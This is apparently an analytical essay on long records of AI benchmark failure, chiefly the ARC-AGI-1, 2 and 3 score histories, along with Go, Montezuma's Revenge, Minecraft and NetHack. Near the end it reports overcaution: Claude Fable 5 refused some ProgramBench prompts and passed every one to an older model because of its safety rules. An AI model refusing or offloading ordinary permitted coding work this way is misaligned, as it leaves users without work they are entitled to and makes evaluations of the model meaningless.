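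Other released models took most of 2025 to pass the preview's lower score. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports 65.7% for GPT-5 and about 68% for xAI's Grok 4. By July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 97.5%, close to the benchmark's maximum.

### What program search scored in the same years

While GPT-3 and GPT-4 scored near zero, simpler software did much better. In 2020 Chollet and others held a contest with $20,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on a later version of the benchmark, reports that 913 teams entered and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles.

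The winning entry used brute-force program search over a hand-written library of small grid operations, such as rotating a shape or changing a colour. It tried combinations of these operations until it found one that turned every example input into its output, then ran that combination on the test grid. The method becomes impractical as rules require longer chains of operations. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 possible chains of two and 100 million chains of four.

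| Year | OpenAI's models | Best contest entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3: 0% | 20% |
| 2023 | GPT-4: near 0 | 33% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o: 5%; o1-preview: 18%; o3 preview: 75.7% and 87.5% | 55.5% |

The contest entries and the OpenAI models were tested on different puzzles, so small gaps between the columns mean little. The contest entries also ran on very little hardware. In 2024, each had to finish 100 puzzles in under 12 hours on a single graphics card.

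Chollet and colleagues later found that the 2020 entries had, between them, solved 49% of the private puzzles. They concluded that much of the benchmark was too easy to solve by brute force to be a good signal of progress towards general intelligence. Low scores therefore did not mean that the puzzles were beyond computers, or even that all of them needed much intelligence.

Some neural networks also scored well above zero. No entry based on deep learning (the training of large neural networks, including language models) scored above 1% in the 2020 contest. By late 2023, however, a team called MindsAI was using test-time training, which means training a language model further on the examples in each puzzle before asking for the answer. MindsAI finished 2023 with the top score of 33% and reached 55.5% in 2024, but it was ineligible to win the 2024 contest because it did not publish its code.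 The winner, a team called the ARChitects, scored 53.5% using the same general method and a small language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

The flat record belonged to a much narrower class: general-purpose language models whose parameters stayed fixed during the test and which answered straight away.

### What people inferred before o3

Chollet's theory of language models predicted their low scores. In his account, a language model stores millions of small programs learned from human writing, then retrieves and applies the one that best fits the prompt. With enough training data, this can produce skill at almost any task. But each ARC puzzle has a new rule, so the solver has to combine known pieces into a new program, which Chollet thought language models could not do. By his theory, a larger model would store more programs but still could not combine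 them.

GPT-4's score fitted the theory's clear prediction. Chollet defended the theory in June 2024 on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, where he spoke of people "confusing skill and intelligence". That month he and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched ARC Prize 2024, a contest offering $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%.

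In some later statements, they claimed more than that scaling had failed. After testing o1-preview in September, ARC Prize expected systems like it to keep struggling with problems that need entirely new reasoning. In October, Knoop and Chollet (2024) wrote in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning "is not enough to beat ARC Prize". Early in December, about two weeks before OpenAI announced the o3 result, Chollet and colleagues argued that the lack of a winner after five months of competition for such large prizes was strong evidence that the solution did not yet exist.

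The failed contest was limited evidence of a capability barrier. Entrants to the main competition could use only about $10 of computing per entry, with no internet access, so their failure could not rule out a more expensive solution. A second leaderboard allowed up to $10,000, and nobody reached 85% there either, but entrants had to build on models that companies had already released. Neither competition could test models that large developers might have been training in private.

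Chollet's theory also faced objections at the time. Direct-answer models had begun to improve, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring 14%. In June 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that worked on the examples, which raised its semi-private score from 5% to 43%. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, pressed Chollet on whether automating most jobs would require general intelligence in this sense. If not, a low ARC score could reflect a real limitation and still be a poor guide to AI's effect on the world.

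Chollet had never ruled out that a system built on a language model could succeed, and in 2019 he had suggested using neural networks to guide a program search. Chollet and colleagues predicted that every leading AI system would adopt program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs to fit a task) or related search techniques within one to two years. They estimated that a method like Greenblatt's could reach 85% if it tried about 100 million programs per puzzle.

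### A barrier for models that answer directly

On the day o3 was announced, Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated" (quoted in Willison, 2024). ARC Prize still maintained in its post that he had been right about scaling. It argued that no amount of extra computing power would have got such results from GPT-4, and that o3 had succeeded because it could recombine its knowledge while working on a puzzle.

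If so, newer models that answered directly should have gone on scoring low. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, published in June 2025, includes several:

| Model | How it answers | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | directly | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | directly | 4.4% |
| Grok 3 | directly | 5.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini (low effort) | after reasoning | 16.5% |
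| Claude Sonnet 4 | after reasoning | 40% |
| o3 (high effort) | after reasoning | 60.8% |

Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini, both from xAI, make the most useful comparison. The smaller model, when it reasoned first, scored three times as high as Grok 3. Grok 3 did no better than GPT-4o had a year earlier, even though the puzzles had become famous by then. This supports Chollet's prediction about scaling.

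These results fit a severe handicap better than an absolute limit, because the scores were low but not zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14% is hard to explain if the model could not handle new rules at all, unless the puzzles it solved were less new than their makers intended. GPT-4.1-Nano adds little evidence, since it was the smallest model in its family. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results leave open what a much larger direct-answer model might do.

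It has also become harder to define what counts as answering directly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark of interactive games, with its reasoning effort set to none. But the model used a harness OpenAI had built, and the games respond to each move, so it was not producing a whole solution at once.

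ARC Prize went further in its post, saying that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything". Outsiders did not know o3's architecture, and ARC Prize admitted that it could only speculate about how the model worked. Its best guess was that o3 searched through many possible lines of written reasoning, guided by some kind of evaluator model. The improvement could equally have come from training or from how much computing the model used per answer. The scores are evidence that something beyond GPT-style scaling mattered, but they do not show what it was.

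Whether o3 refuted the claim that deep learning was not enough depends on how one classifies o3. ARC Prize described it as a form of program search guided by deep learning, which was roughly what Chollet had recommended. ARC Prize acknowledged two differences from his proposal: o3's "programs" were written reasoning that no computer could run and check, and its training relied on examples of human reasoning. A critic could fairly object that if a language model trained to reason counts as program search, the claim about deep learning ruled out much less than it had seemed to.

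### Ability that testers had not drawn out

GPT-4o may instead have already had much of the necessary ability. Greenblatt's 43% is the strongest evidence, because he didn't change the model itself. At least on the puzzles it solved, GPT-4o could write a program that expressed the rule, though it often needed a great many tries. The 5% score correctly measured how GPT-4o did when it gave a single direct answer, but it was a poor guide to what people could build with the model.

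Greenblatt's result is compatible with the idea that having to answer directly handicapped GPT-4o. The model did badly when it had to write the grid at once, and much better when it could make many attempts and use the examples to choose between them. Whether Greenblatt drew out a hidden ability or built a new system with GPT-4o as a part depends only on where one draws the system's boundary.

Hidden ability alone explains o3's score less completely. OpenAI had trained o3 further, and that training may have created new abilities, made old ones easier to use, or both. Increasing the number of samples from 6 to 1,024, with the model unchanged, added 12 percentage points. But o3 had already reached 75.7% with six samples, so a very large number of attempts was not the main cause of the jump.

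Very small networks also give reason to doubt that success on ARC-AGI-1 required an ability only large language models have. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 7 million parameters that scored 45% and one with 76,000 that scored 20–34%. Both adapted to individual puzzles, and neither had a large store of general knowledge.

### Practice on the benchmark's format

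Those small networks also show how much specialised practice can raise scores. Successful contest teams trained their models on large collections of artificial ARC-style puzzles, including one of 400,000. OpenAI told ARC Prize only that it had used 75% of the public training set. Part of o3's 75.7% may well reflect familiarity with this kind of puzzle rather than a general gain in reasoning.

The released o3 is the best available check on how much direct ARC training contributed to the preview's score. It had no such training and still reached 60.8%, about twelve times GPT-4o's score and 15 points below the preview. Lower computing power and tuning for products may also have contributed to that gap, so the effect of direct training was probably smaller than 15 points. This estimate is rough because the two were different models, and indirect exposure to the puzzles could have helped the released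 one too.

Practice seems to have helped much less when systems could not adapt during the test. Chollet and colleagues say that no system that predicted the answer grid directly with fixed parameters had scored above 11%, while test-time training brought similar systems to over 50%. Their own table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14%, so 11% cannot be a firm ceiling. But even from 14%, the rise to over 50% is too large for familiarity with the format to explain all of it.

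Practice matters more for the later scores. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 80.0% in November 2025, had trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 data. ARC Prize noted that by December 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported ARC scores when they released models. Once developers compete on a benchmark, a rise from 80% to 97% is weaker evidence of how a model handles puzzles that nobody anticipated.

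The handicap on direct answers explains more of the results than either of the other two explanations. It predicted the low scores of Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick. It also fits the success of methods as different as test-time training, program writing and long reasoning, which all involve further work on each puzzle before answering. Greenblatt's result shows that GPT-4o already had some of the ability behind o3's success. Training on ARC puzzles probably raised the o3 preview's score, but the released o3 did well without it.

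### What an observer could have concluded in mid-2024

At the end of June 2024, an observer had good reason to expect that a larger GPT-style model, asked for an immediate answer, would score far below 85% on ARC-AGI-1. Scores had barely risen over three generations of models, Chollet's theory offered an explanation, and even Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained far below 85%.

The same observer had no good reason to rule out a successful system built mainly on a language model. MindsAI had reached 33% with the help of test-time training, and Greenblatt had passed 40% with GPT-4o. Both had used extra computation on each puzzle and scored several times as high as GPT-4o did when prompted directly. The observer could reasonably have expected a large jump in scores if a leading developer built something similar into a model.

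An observer could not have predicted from the record when that would happen. Laplace's rule, with GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o as four failures, gives the next model a 17% chance of success, but OpenAI was about to change how it trained its models. As in the multiplication example, the earlier scores were almost no help in predicting the effect of the new training, because none of those models had received it. To judge whether the low scores would last, a forecaster needed to find out what the developers planned to change.

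## ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3: two shorter records, 2025 and 2026

ARC Prize has released two more benchmarks since the first, and the best models scored close to zero on both at launch. A system passed 50% on ARC-AGI-2 within nine months, and one passed 50% on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six. Anyone who took the launch scores as evidence of a barrier made the same mistake that people had made in 2024.

### Harder puzzles in the same format

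ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. Its puzzles keep the format of the first benchmark, but their rules are more complex. Models that answered without extended reasoning scored 0%, and reasoning systems scored below 4%. Three months earlier, the o3 preview had passed 75% on the first benchmark. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and that at least two people solved each one in the final set.

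| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Direct-answer models | 0% |
| March 2025 | Reasoning systems | below 4% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |

A refinement loop is software that prompts a model to propose solutions, checks them against the example grids and sends the results back for another try. The one in the table, built by Poetiq, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31.

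The direct-answer models' zeros repeated the pattern seen on ARC-AGI-1. The reasoning systems' low scores are the more useful test, because later systems of the same general kind overcame them. Anyone who took those scores in March 2025 as a limit on reasoning models would have been wrong by the end of the year.

Practice with the format may explain part of the rise in scores. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the benchmark's usual colour names for the cells, although the prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned ARC. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data. ARC Prize believes such familiarity helps models on both grid benchmarks, but cannot say how much. It still regards the gains as real progress because models had learned to adapt to tasks less like their training data.

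### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 came out a year later and replaced the puzzles with 135 turn-based games. ARC Prize's launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. On each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions with uninformative names such as ACTION3. The player must find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge in harder levels. In one game, the player must turn a container the right way round and dip it in paint to copy a target pattern.

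The launch post gave people a score of 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. The human figure means that at least two people beat each game, and individual players did much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, an April 2026 study of 458 people, lists results for the 25 public games, which players finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

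The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline. To score 100%, a model must finish every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. Slow or partial success adds very little to the score. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first of eight levels in one game and scored 0.15% for that game, compared with the 12.5% that one level would be worth if all eight counted equally. In another game it completed the first of seven levels and scored 2.04%. A model can therefore finish levels in several games and still score below 1% overall.

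In April 2026 ARC Prize changed the baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median player. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the old baseline impossible to reach. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that very efficient play on one level could make up for a poor score on another.

ARC Prize estimates that the two changes together added about half a percentage point to the scores of both people and models. That is negligible beside a score of 30%, but more than any model's entire score in March. The best model at launch scored 0.37% under the old rule, and the best in May scored 0.43%, presumably under the new one. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, gives 0.51% as the best verified score at launch, which would make sense if ARC Prize had rescored the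 March runs. In that case, the best score did not improve between March and May.

### From 0.4% to 81%

The scores below come from ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes. ARC Prize lists the two July results in its own table. The December figure comes from *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on that year's results (Faisal, 2026).

The last column shows how far latent ability (C − D) would have had to rise since the previous row to produce the new score, under the S-shaped curve from the first section with α = 1.

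| 2026 | Model | Score | Implied rise in C − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.37% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 0.2 |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1.3 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | 1.7 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 1.6 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.4 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 0.9 |

On this measure, the rise from 0.43% to 1.5% was nearly as large as the rise from 30% to 63%, though it added only one percentage point. The curve is a rough guide here, because it describes the share of questions a model gets right, while the ARC-AGI-3 score also penalises slow play. Still, a forecaster using it in mid-July would have come close to the next result. Another step of 1.7 from 7.78% leads to 32%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. In May the curve would not have helped, because the scores had barely moved and there was no trend to extend.

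In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July commentary, the writer Alberto extrapolated the trend in scores and guessed, almost correctly, that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that preserves its reasoning between moves, and 70.3% in the standard harness. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the 100% in November as the first perfect score.

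Developers moved beyond near-zero scores at different times. A week after GPT-5.6 Sol's result, ARC Prize listed xAI's Grok 4.5 at 0.32%, and in August Grok 4.6 reached only 2.11%. Someone who followed only xAI's models would still have seen a flat record in mid-July, even though another company had already made progress.

ARC Prize predicted in December 2025 that ARC-AGI-3 would require new ideas. A month later, Chollet and colleagues wrote that the performance of reasoning models was still "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that the models reasoned well only in areas their training had covered. Knowledge of the world helps little in the games, so the later scores are evidence against a strong version of that claim. They don't show whether new ideas were necessary, because OpenAI and Anthropic may have found some or improved methods they already had.

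Another explanation, from a reader of Alberto's commentary, was that developers always beat such benchmarks by building large collections of similar tasks for their models to practise on. Consistent with this, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the hidden ones (7.8%), although ARC Prize says the public games are harder. But with only 25 public games, each finished game is worth about four points, so luck could explain most of the difference.

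### What 160 replays foretold

ARC Prize records every move in its tests, which makes it possible to examine why a model scored near zero. In May 2026 it published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 160 replays from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize staff wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

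They found three common patterns of failure:

- **A correct observation that led to no correct theory of the game.** In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth move that one action turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it. It never combined the two to copy the target. This was the most common pattern.
- **A false analogy with a familiar game.** The models took unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong and others, then wasted moves on rules that did not apply. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout.
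- **A win that taught the wrong lesson.** Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves with a mistaken idea of what a click did. The level was forgiving enough for this not to matter. The second level was not, and the model never recovered.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 more often came up with the right idea but kept considering others and never turned it into a plan.

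The May study was a good guide to later improvements, each of which supplied something it had found missing. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published a month later, reports that the new model interpreted the games as objects and systems, where its predecessor had interpreted them as pictures, though it still committed to a wrong sub-goal. ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-5.6 Sol, which Alberto quotes, says that the model "correctly orients itself in a new environment first". It nearly always worked out the main mechanics, and lost games later, when it had to plan. GPT-6 Astra went further and kept notes in its own compact code, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next.

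The study did not indicate how soon this would happen. Its description of what the models lacked would have fit a gap lasting four months or ten years. The replays did contain some evidence of latent ability, such as completed first levels and correct ideas that a model failed to use. ARC Prize mainly drew a different conclusion from them, also correct, that early success could be misleading.

The second pattern may have made prior knowledge look like more of a handicap than it was, because the study had only failed or nearly failed runs to examine and could not compare a harmful analogy with a useful one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections. This knowledge also came from outside the games, but here it fitted.

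It also overlooked a cause outside the models. Prompted partly by the study, OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's games and found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. A model in that position has to work out the game again each turn, which could easily look like GPT-5.5's habit of reopening settled questions. These deletions cannot be the whole explanation, though, since later models reached 62.7% and 81.2% in the standard harness.

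### The prediction about action efficiency

ARC Prize made a more specific forecast before the launch, when no frontier model could finish a game. It expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing AI from people, because even a model that solved a game would need far more exploration than a person.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the forecast failed. The model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The comparison is demanding because the baseline is the median among players who completed the level, which excludes everyone who got stuck. These figures come from a run in which the model could keep its reasoning between moves, so they don't measure Astra's efficiency in the standard harness.

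ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern. Programs that search by brute force still take far more actions than people, but a frontier model that understands a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a person. If so, models wasted moves in early 2026 because they didn't understand the games, and stopped once they did. Understanding a game and playing it efficiently would then be mostly one obstacle, though ARC Prize had treated them as two.

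The action count leaves out the thinking between moves. Astra's run cost about $17,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The result shows that Astra needed less experience of a game than people did, which is what ARC Prize had made its prediction about.

### What small offline systems scored

In December 2025, ARC Prize also forecast that AI systems could reach the accuracy needed for the Grand Prize on the grid puzzles through engineering alone, but that reaching the required efficiency would take new science. The yearly contest tests accuracy and efficiency together, since entries must run offline on limited hardware.

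The 2025 winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 each. In 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, which earned the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%. Commercial models also became cheaper. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that the model scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, at four cents a puzzle.

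One of the top-ranked entries suggests that engineering also closed much of the efficiency gap. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard using four modest graphics cards within a 12-hour limit. Several copies of an open language model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another copy inspects and revises their answers. To fit the model on the hardware, Frieder removed some of its components and stored others at only three bits per number. He credits the result to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

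Offline systems also did well on the games. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using one graphics card. Frieder's model learned each game by testing ideas in short bursts of moves and keeping files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Frieder did not train it on the test games.

These results count against the idea that the models of early 2025 failed only because they were too small. By the end of that year, the 7-million-parameter network that did well on ARC-AGI-1 had scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, where much larger direct-answer models had scored zero in March. In 2026 a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) reports a score of 13.33% on the public evaluation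 puzzles with no neural network at all. Its program searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, and takes 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor.

A system didn't need to be large to score above zero, but size still seems to matter for the highest scores. The leading offline entries also drew heavily on what large developers had already built. Frieder's hardware was small, but the model had 176 billion parameters before compression and benefited from the computing power its original developer had used to train it. Halfway through the ARC-AGI-3 contest, Tufa Labs was leading with a 27-billion-parameter model. ARC Prize says the team credited its gains to better base models and the use of images, and found that hand-built tools made the model worse.

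### Three records or one?

Each ARC benchmark gave way faster than the one before.

| Benchmark | Launch | First system past 50% | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | late 2024 | about 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | by December 2025 | under 9 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026 | just over 5 months |

The speed-up is partly due to more frequent releases. OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed flat from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, four generations in four years. On ARC-AGI-3, the flat period covered only OpenAI's launch model and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score was published two months after GPT-5.5's. By then developers were also competing on ARC scores, which they had not done for most of the flat period on ARC-AGI-1.

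The two later records were also weaker evidence of a barrier from the start. ARC Prize designs each version to be easy for people and hard for current AI, so low scores at launch are at least partly a result of the design. Without the launch scores, the flat part of the ARC-AGI-3 record consists of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which were released close together and ran in the same harness. By the reasoning in the second section, two such failures should hardly have changed anyone's belief in a barrier.

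The fact that all three records ended is also easy to overinterpret, because the cases have much in common. The benchmarks share a designer, a theory of intelligence and a preference for tasks that ordinary people can learn quickly, and the same few companies ended the records of the leading models. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that some system will pass 50% on the next ARC benchmark within six years of its launch. Laplace's rule gives (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials, which is 80% if the three cases count separately and 67% if they count as one. If the correlation between them is 0.5, a figure invented for illustration, the formula for judges whose errors are correlated turns three cases into 1.5, and the estimate becomes 71%. Under this rule, the way the cases are counted changes the estimate less than one might expect.

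The choice of tasks matters more, because every ARC task has a definite solution that people have found and a program can check. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. All three records ended, which is good evidence about tasks of this kind when well-funded developers are trying to solve them. It is much weaker evidence about tasks that no person has solved, or whose success is hard to measure.

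Faisal reports that ARC Prize hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a system to create new ideas as well as apply known ones. ARC Prize said in September that it was also exploring how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves. If the first models score near zero on ARC-AGI-4, that will mostly confirm that its designers chose the tasks well.

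## Other long records of failure, ended and still standing

All three ARC records of failure ended, but the benchmarks are closely related, so we need other tasks to learn how such records usually turn out. We chose these tasks by a rule, because hand-picked examples can make failure look either temporary or permanent. We include a record if the task and the standard of success stayed the same, the scores were at or near zero throughout, and the failures covered at least three generations or two years. For systems older than today's language models, a generation is a new program or training method.

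ARC-AGI-1 meets this rule. The two later ARC benchmarks do not, because systems started scoring well on them too soon.

### Go against professionals

The first programs to play complete games of Go appeared in the late 1960s. For more than 45 years afterwards, no program beat a professional in an even game on the full board. Go allows too many moves for the deep look-ahead that worked in chess, and nobody could write a good formula for judging an unfinished game.

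Professional Go players seldom played programs without a handicap because the games were so one-sided. They usually let the program start with extra stones on the board. In the late 1990s, strong players could give the best programs 25 stones or more and still win. In 2008, a program called MoGo beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap. Zen beat one with four stones in 2012, and Crazy Stone did the same in 2013 and 2014. Most of this progress came from Monte Carlo tree search, a method introduced in 2006 that evaluates a position by playing many partly random games from it.

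In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in even games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. AlphaGo kept the tree search but added neural networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions. DeepMind had trained them on human games and then on games AlphaGo played against itself. AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when Crazy Stone had a four-stone handicap.

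The shrinking handicaps showed that programs were improving while their score in even games stayed at zero, but they were an uncertain guide to when that score would change. The fall from nine stones to four took about three and a half years, and at that pace programs would have needed no handicap by early 2015. But by spring 2014 they had been stuck at four stones for two years. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, disliked making predictions but told *Wired* that May that winning without a handicap might take another ten years, and it took less than two.

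### Montezuma's Revenge

In 2015 DeepMind published results for DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. It played more than half of them at roughly the level of a professional games tester. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an explorer hunts for treasure in an underground maze, it scored zero, while the tester averaged 4,367 points.

The first points in this game come from picking up a key. To reach it, the explorer must climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and then to another ladder, get past a rolling skull and climb again. DQN explored by making random moves, which almost never complete that sequence. It learned only from points, so without reaching the key it had nothing to learn from. Improved versions such as Double DQN and the dueling network explored in the same way and also scored zero.

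Researchers ended the record by rewarding novelty. In 2016 a DeepMind team gave the agent a bonus for reaching screens it had rarely seen, and its average score rose above 3,000. A 2017 descendant of DQN without such a bonus still scored zero. Two methods from 2018 did better than the human tester. OpenAI's random network distillation, which also rewards reaching unfamiliar screens, averaged about 8,000. Uber's Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 by returning to promising places it had already found and exploring from there.

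### A diamond in Minecraft

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player must gather wood, make tools, mine stone, make better tools, find and smelt iron, and make an iron pickaxe. In 2019 researchers launched MineRL, a contest to build agents that could learn to do this from recordings of human play and a limited amount of practice. An agent could earn 1,571 points across 12 milestones, including 1,024 for the diamond. The best entry in 2019 averaged about 62 points, roughly what an agent earned by reaching stone tools. No agent found a diamond that year or the next.

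The record ended in 2021 for programs of any kind, when the organisers added an easier track that allowed hand-written rules and entrants in that track got a diamond. It ended in 2022 for networks that learned from human play, when OpenAI trained a network on 70,000 hours of internet video of people playing and then had it practise with rewards. That network found diamonds and sometimes went on to make a diamond pickaxe. The record ended in 2023 for systems that learned from scratch, when Google DeepMind and University of Toronto researchers released DreamerV3, an algorithm that found diamonds without human examples.

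All three records of failure ended when researchers changed how the system searched, explored or learned, not when they built a larger version of it. Handicap stones and Minecraft milestones had shown partial progress beforehand, but DQN's zero on *Montezuma's Revenge* did not show how close the system was to scoring.

### Zeros that remained in 2026

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is the clearest case of a record of failure that still stands. Researchers released a version for testing AI in 2020, and by July 2026 no one had published a win by a language model. Testers usually report the progress score from BALROG, a games benchmark. According to *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), the score runs from 0% at the start of the game to 100% for a win. In between, it is the share of human players who won after reaching the same dungeon depth or experience level.

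When BALROG came out in late 2024, the best model averaged about 1.5%. The best published game before *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached 20.6%. *PRO-LONG* gave coding agents a searchable log of everything that had happened in the game. Their best single run reached 25.7%, and the best game in a series of five in the same dungeon reached 40.8%. There are still no wins, but progress scores have risen, much as handicaps fell in Go.

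A score of 25.7% does not mean the model had a one-in-four chance of winning, since a reckless player can rush down to a depth that human players usually reach only when well prepared. The test may also have kept wins at zero, because Fox and colleagues allowed 20,000 actions per game and say that a win often takes tens of thousands. A hand-written program called BotHack won an older version of NetHack in 2015, so the game is not beyond all software.

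Other zeros from 2026 are too recent to count as long records of failure. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a working program and its documentation, but not its source code, and asked them to write a program that behaved the same way. None fully solved any task, and the best model passed 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Vetto, a company that released its own version of the benchmark, explains in *ProgramBench Vetted* that the 200 tasks range from small utilities to large projects such as the SQLite database, and that a task counts as solved only if every hidden test passes. It also reports faults in the original, including duplicated tests and problems with fairness.

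A model generation can appear in a benchmark record without really being tested, as a later model's run on ProgramBench shows. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some test prompts and passed others to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because of its safety rules. On ProgramBench the fallback rate was 100%, so a zero from that run would have been almost no evidence about Fable 5.

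*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), published in November, introduced a harder software test with 69 tasks. Each task is a chain of 5 to 15 large requests, such as writing an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then updating it through four later versions. An agent must build on its own earlier code, and it solves the task only if it earns full credit at every step. Nine models each attempted every task four times, and 38 tasks went unsolved. But these results come from a single round of tests on models available at about the same time, so they fall well short of covering three generations or two years.

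In the same study, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of individual steps but completed only 18.5% of its attempts at whole tasks. Across all nine models, a step that followed a successful one succeeded 70% of the time. At that rate, an agent that has passed the first of eight steps would pass all of the other seven about 8% of the time. At a rate of 90%, it would do so about 48% of the time. Many of the 38 zeros could therefore disappear after a moderate gain in reliability. The zeros on version-upgrade tasks may last longer, since 16 of those 20 tasks remained unsolved.

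*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports another set of November results in which nearly every model scored exactly zero on finance and legal tasks. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, but the paper does not list finance or law among the affected areas. These results were also only a month old in early December.

| Task | Flat period | What failed | Status |
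|---|---|---|---|
| Beating a Go professional without a handicap | late 1960s to 2015 | All programs | Ended |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2015 to 2016 | DQN and its early successors | Ended |
| Minecraft diamond | 2019 to 2021 | Entries in two yearly contests | Ended |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 to 2024 | Four generations of OpenAI models | Ended |
| Winning NetHack | 2020 to at least July 2026 | Learning agents, including language models since 2024 | Stands |
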